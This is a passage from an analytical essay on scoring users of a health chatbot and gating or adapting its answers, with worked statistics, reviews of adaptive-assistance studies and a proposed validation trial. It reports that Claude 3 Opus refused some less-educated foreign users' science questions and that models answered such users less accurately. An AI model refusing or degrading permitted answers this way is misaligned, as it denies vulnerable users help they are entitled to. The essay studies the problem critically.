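This is also a much better test than any in the previous sections. If scores and safety both follow bell curves, a test needs a correlation with safety of roughly 0.7 to get 80% of each group right. Correlations between a short measure and later reliance are more likely to be around 0.3, if that. With a correlation of *r*, the chance that someone who scores in the top half also belongs to the safer half is

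1/2 + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

For *r* = 0.3 this is about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. An operator who used such a test to flag the 260 lowest scorers would catch about 45 of the 100 least safe users, compared with 26 if the operator flagged 260 people at random.

### Warnings, delays and refusals

Whether 31% is high enough to act on depends on what happens to the people with a flag. Let *b* be the harm that a measure prevents when it is applied to an unsafe user, and *c* the cost it imposes on a safe one. The measure does more good than harm if the user's chance of being unsafe is above

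*c* ÷ (*b* + *c*)

The ratios in the next table are invented. An extra warning takes a safe user a second to read, so its threshold is very low. A ten-second delay before each answer is more annoying. A refusal may harm a safe user as much as it helps an unsafe one, since both may need an answer. The last two columns show which users should get each measure if the operator uses the 80% test or a test with a correlation of 0.3.

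| Measure | *b* ÷ *c* | Threshold | 80% test | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra warning | 49 | 2% | everyone | everyone |
| Ten-second delay | 4 | 20% | flagged users | nobody |
| Refusal | 1 | 50% | nobody | nobody |

A score changes the decision only if the threshold lies between the risk among users who passed and the risk among those who didn't. For the 80% test, that range is 2.7% to 31%. For the weaker test, it is about 7% to 17%. The thresholds in all three rows fall outside this narrower range, so the operator would do best to ignore the weaker test's score.

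Moving the pass mark has limited benefit. With a correlation of 0.3, only about three in ten of even the lowest-scoring 1% of users would be among the least safe 100. That proportion is enough to justify a delay but well below the threshold for a refusal.

The ratios are hard to know. Warnings do little harm until people see so many that they ignore them all. A refusal may even do harm if the user takes the question to another chatbot that has no safeguards.

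### Predicting harm and preventing it

Arguments for profiling often confuse the claim that the score predicts unsafe reliance with the claim that the different treatment helps the people who receive it more than it would help everybody else. The first can be true and the second false, as in these invented figures for the share of wrong answers that users accept.

| | Ordinary chatbot | With a delay | Reduction |
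|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| High scorers | 20% | 5% | 15 points |

The score predicts over-reliance very well, but the delay works equally well for both groups, so the operator has no reason to use the score and should give everyone the delay. Statisticians would say there is no interaction between score and treatment, because the effect of the delay doesn't depend on the score.

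If the delay reduced high scorers' acceptance of wrong answers by only 2 points, there would be an interaction of 13 points. Even that might not justify profiling, because 2 points could still be worth ten seconds. A profile is useful only if the best treatment for one group is not the best for the other, and its value is

average result with profiling − best average result from treating everyone alike

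Swaroop and colleagues tested AI assistance on alien puzzles. Matching the assistance to each person helped people who over-relied on AI, but across all participants it did no better than always showing the advice first.

A score could also be useful without predicting over-reliance. For example, a reading test might show who benefits from a diagram, even if it doesn't show who accepts wrong doses from an AI.

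### What adaptive systems have achieved

*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes software that learned from data which kind of help to give. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for an invented person, such as a cook who wanted to become more flexible and lose weight. On each question, the AI could give no help, a recommendation with a reason, the reason alone, or a recommendation on request.

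First, 142 people worked with help chosen more or less at random. The software sorted their decisions into 64 situations. These depended on the kind of question, whether the AI was right, two measures of what the person knew, and whether the person's need for cognition was above or below the median on a four-question test. It then used Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of how well each kind of help works in each situation. When the aim is to get the current question right, the estimate changes after each answer as follows:

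new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (result − old estimate)

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *α* sets how far one result moves the estimate. The finished system gives the type of help with the highest estimate for the situation.

Buçinca and colleagues tested this system on 316 new people and then on another 964. In both experiments, people were significantly more accurate with it than when they got a recommendation and a reason on every question. In the larger experiment, it also beat both giving only reasons and choosing the help at random. People with a low need for cognition got 77% right in that experiment, while the AI was right 73% of the time.

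The personality profile probably contributed little to this. When the software was optimized for accuracy, the help it chose did not differ significantly between people with high and low need for cognition (*p* = .10). For both groups, it mainly learned to withhold advice when the AI was wrong. It could do so because the researchers had given it information about when the AI was wrong, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. No comparison group used a system that had this information but ignored personality, so the experiments can't show how much the profile added.

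When the software instead aimed to teach people about exercise, it chose different help for the two groups (*p* = .002). It more often gave people with a low need for cognition a reason without a recommendation. In the first experiment, these people learned more with the teaching version than with the accuracy version, but the second experiment did not replicate this result.

*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues) compared personal treatment with uniform treatment more directly. Its tool, Modiste, starts with no information about a user. It tries different kinds of help and records whether the user then answers correctly. For each new question, one version finds similar questions the user has already answered and tends to choose the kind of help with which the user made the fewest mistakes.

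In one experiment, 30 people identified animals in photographs. The researchers spoiled some images so that an AI prediction was useful for some animals and a consensus of human labellers was useful for others. Participants made significantly fewer errors with this version of Modiste than with any uniform policy, including one learned from ten earlier participants (*p* < 0.001).

In the other experiment, 50 people answered questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and American foreign policy, with or without answers from a 2022 language model. Tailoring the help to each person worked no better than showing everyone the model's answers, because most people did better with them.

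These results fit the formula for the value of profiling. The researchers built the photograph task so that no single kind of help was best throughout. The second task is closer to the health chatbot, and profiling brought no gain there on average. Both experiments were small, with five or ten people per policy. Bhatt and colleagues measured errors over the last ten questions, which leaves out most of the mistakes people made while the tool was still trying different kinds of help. Modiste also needs to be given the right answer after every question, which the operator of a health chatbot usually can't provide.

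In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) adapted the AI to how much people trusted it at that moment. Lay people answered science questions and doctors diagnosed invented patients, and both groups rated their trust from 0 to 10 after each of 30 problems. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

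When a user's trust was below 5, the adaptive AI explained why its answer might be right. When trust was above 8, it explained why its answer might be wrong, which reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%, depending on the task, compared with no explanation.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested giving everyone the same kind of explanation every time. This generally helped less than adapting the explanations, and doctors who always saw supporting explanations made less accurate decisions than those who saw none. This pattern would justify adapting the AI to the user. But each condition had only 20 doctors or 30 lay people, and the researchers tested whether adapted explanations differed significantly from no explanation, not from uniform explanations. Explanations may also change how much people trust the AI, so the moments of high trust in two conditions may come from different kinds of people.

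In a later experiment, a forced ten-second pause when trust was high reduced over-reliance on the science questions. The experiment had no group that always had to pause, so an operator can't tell from it whether pausing everyone would work as well.

A profile taken at sign-up is also poorly suited to measuring trust that rises and falls within half an hour. The researchers tried to infer trust from the course of the interaction instead, but their methods performed poorly, with an F1 score of at most 0.5 for detecting either high or low trust. An operator who wanted to adapt to users' trust would have to keep asking them about it.

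### The arguments over gating

Gating means making access, or fuller answers, depend on a score. Supporters argue that it prevents harm to people who can't handle an AI's mistakes and lets everyone else get more useful answers.

How much gating achieves depends on what users would get without it. If everyone would otherwise get the fuller answers, the gate in the 1,000-user example protects 80 unsafe users and restricts 180 safe ones. If everyone would otherwise get the cautious version, the same gate gives fuller answers to 720 safe users but also exposes 20 unsafe ones to them. The case for gating in this second situation seems stronger the worse the cautious version is. For example, a nurse who gets a paragraph of warnings with every dose may stop using the chatbot.

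But a gate does little to protect users who pass, and they may account for most of the harm. Suppose each of the 1,000 users receives one wrong answer, which unsafe users accept 50% of the time and safe users 10% of the time. The 100 unsafe users accept 50 wrong answers, and the 900 safe users accept 90 because there are more of them. If a safeguard halves these rates, the total changes as follows.

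| Policy | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| No safeguard | 140 |
| Safeguard for the 260 flagged users | 111 |
| Safeguard for everyone | 70 |
| No safeguard, but a fifth fewer wrong answers | 112 |

The last row is relevant to the objection that gating shifts responsibility onto users. A developer who made the chatbot wrong a fifth less often would do about as much good as the gate, without testing anybody. Gating draws attention to the user's competence and away from the chatbot's. It also leaves a record that the operator can point to when something goes wrong, such as proof that a user who accepted a lethal dose had passed the test.

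The 20 unsafe users who pass may be worse off than if there had been no test. The operator has removed some of their warnings, and passing could make them less careful because it implies that they can judge medical advice.

Users who fail the test have different reasons to object to being refused answers. Those who have no doctor nearby, or can't afford one, lose the most from a refusal. Some will fail because of dyslexia, poor eyesight or working in a second language rather than because they believe whatever a chatbot says. An operator who wants to limit this harm can still give flagged users the substance of every answer and add safeguards, such as a delay or a question about other medicines.

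The scheme also creates sensitive data. A record that someone repeatedly misjudged medical advice could interest an employer or an insurer, and typing patterns might reveal a tremor. The operator could store only the result and delete the answers, but then nobody could check later whether the test had been fair or had predicted anything.

### When the errors fall on some groups more than others

A test with an 80% success rate overall can work much less well for some groups of users than for others. Suppose half of the 1,000 users speak English as a first language and half don't, with 50 unsafe users in each half. The test flags 80% of the unsafe users in both groups. But because some of its questions are awkwardly worded, it flags 30% of the safe second-language speakers and only 10% of the safe first-language speakers. The overall figures match those in the first table, but 135 of the 180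 false flags fall on second-language speakers. A flag is also weaker evidence that a second-language speaker is unsafe, since only 23% of the flagged second-language speakers are unsafe, compared with 47% of the flagged first-language speakers.

Better wording might solve that problem, but another would remain even if the test had the same error rates in both groups. If 5% of one group and 15% of the other were unsafe, 17% of the flagged users in the first group would actually be unsafe, compared with 41% in the second. When groups differ in this way, an operator with an imperfect test can't equalize both the error rates and the share of flagged users who are unsafe, and has to decide which matters more.

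The treatment can be unfair too, because a language model given information about a user may give that user worse answers. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested this by giving GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B multiple-choice questions preceded by short biographies of invented users. Of the questions, 817 covered common misconceptions and 1,000 came from science exams.

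On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users than when given no biography. On the science questions, the drop was clear for Claude 3 Opus but not statistically significant for GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% without a biography. In one refusal, it said the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences", though it answered such questions correctly for other users.

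That refusal followed much the same reasoning as a user-profiling scheme. The model didn't answer a science question, on the grounds that the user might not cope with the answer. If an operator labels someone a novice in the model's instructions, the model might likewise become less accurate when the operator only wanted it to be more careful.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues caution that language models wrote most of their biographies and may have exaggerated the stereotypes. Few real users introduce themselves this way. The work also appeared in conference proceedings in March 2026, but the models it tested date from 2024 or earlier, so its results are weak evidence about current ones.

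Newer studies have found related problems on other tasks. In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), adding a user profile to a model's memory significantly changed scores on a test of emotional understanding for 11 of 15 models, usually for the worse. Several of the stronger models scored higher when the profile described a wealthy, well-connected user than when it described someone facing economic or social barriers. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) found that GPT-4 and LLaMA answered career questions equally often for people of different identities, but features such as politeness and hedging varied. Counting refusals would have missed this difference.

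*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) had language models decide how to settle real consumer complaints, rewritten in different styles. Changing the wording of a complaint often changed how much money the models awarded, but little of this variation followed the type of person the wording suggested. Rewriting the complaints in one standard style narrowed some gaps between groups but reversed others, and individual decisions stayed unstable. The paper recommends reporting average differences between groups separately from the instability of individual decisions. A health chatbot could treat every group equally on average and still give the same person a different answer after a small change of wording.

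None of these three studies tested whether a competence label makes current models less accurate about medicine. The operator could test this without involving users by asking the chatbot the same thousand questions under each label and comparing accuracy, refusals and missing warnings.

### How scores age

Operators replace their models often, and a score measured with one model may not hold for the next. In an experiment by von Felten and colleagues, participants relied on themselves far more with one diagnostic tool than with another equally accurate one.

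Even if nobody's behaviour changes, a better model can remove the reason for treating users differently. The ten-second delay prevents harm only when the chatbot is wrong. Suppose the ratio of 4 in the table of measures applies to a chatbot that is wrong 20 times in 100, and a new model is wrong 5 times in 100. The delay now prevents a quarter as much harm but inconveniences safe users as much as before, so the ratio falls to 1 and the threshold rises from 20% to 50%. The flagged users, 31% of whom are unsafe, no longer qualify for a delay.

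This assumes that the remaining errors are no worse than the old ones. If they are harder to spot, users with good scores from last year could miss this year's mistakes. In the experiment by Bhatt and colleagues, Modiste learned to hide the model's answers from people who were good at mathematics, because the model was bad at it. If the model were good at elementary mathematics, the same policy would withhold good advice.

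Users also change. They learn about their own illnesses, forget what they studied for the test, or come to trust a chatbot that has been right for months. The operator could let scores expire after a fixed time and whenever the model changes substantially. It could also treat a small, randomly chosen group of users the same way whatever their scores. If low scorers in that group no longer made more mistakes than high scorers, the operator would know the score had stopped predicting mistakes.

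### How to validate a score

A trial of the health quiz would have to test whether the score predicts unsafe reliance and whether acting on the score helps.

1. Before collecting any data, the researchers publish the questions' scoring rules, the pass mark, the measure of safe reliance and the weights for each kind of error. They can't then choose the pass mark that happens to work best.
2. People who already use a health chatbot take the quiz. The researchers don't tell them their scores.
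3. The researchers randomly assign them to the ordinary chatbot, the cautious one, or a profiled scheme in which low scorers get the cautious version and high scorers the ordinary one.
4. Some weeks later, without announcing the day, the researchers measure reliance on medical cases with known answers. The chatbot gives right advice on most of the cases and wrong advice on some, and participants say what they would do.
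5. The profiled scheme succeeds only if it does less weighted harm than the better of the two uniform versions. The researchers also report the results separately for groups such as second-language speakers.

The cases should describe invented patients, so that nobody acts on a planted error. The researchers must also choose how often the chatbot is wrong. If it is wrong in 5% of cases, as a good chatbot might be, each participant would need 200 cases to see ten wrong answers. If it is wrong in half of them, participants will soon become suspicious. The researchers could compromise by using a higher error rate for most participants and a realistic one for a smaller group, then checking whether the score predicts equally well in both.

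The second claim needs a far larger trial than the first. About 85 people are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. To see what the treatment requires, suppose that the share of wrong answers people accept has a standard deviation of 25 points, and that half of the participants are low scorers and half get the cautious version. With *n* participants, the standard errors are

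average effect of the cautious version: 2 × 25 ÷ √*n*

difference in its effect between low and high scorers: 4 × 25 ÷ √*n*

A trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is about 2.8 times its standard error. Detecting an average effect of 10 points therefore takes about 200 people, and detecting a 10-point difference in effect between low and high scorers takes about 800. The three-group design would need somewhat more, as would any trial in which people drop out during the weeks of waiting. Most of the adaptive systems described above were tested on a few dozen people or fewer in each condition.

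If the scheme succeeds, the researchers should repeat the trial with new participants who know that high scorers get fuller answers and who can retake the quiz. If gaming the quiz lowers the correlation between score and later reliance from 0.3 to 0.1, the chance that a high scorer belongs to the safer half drops from 60% to 53%.
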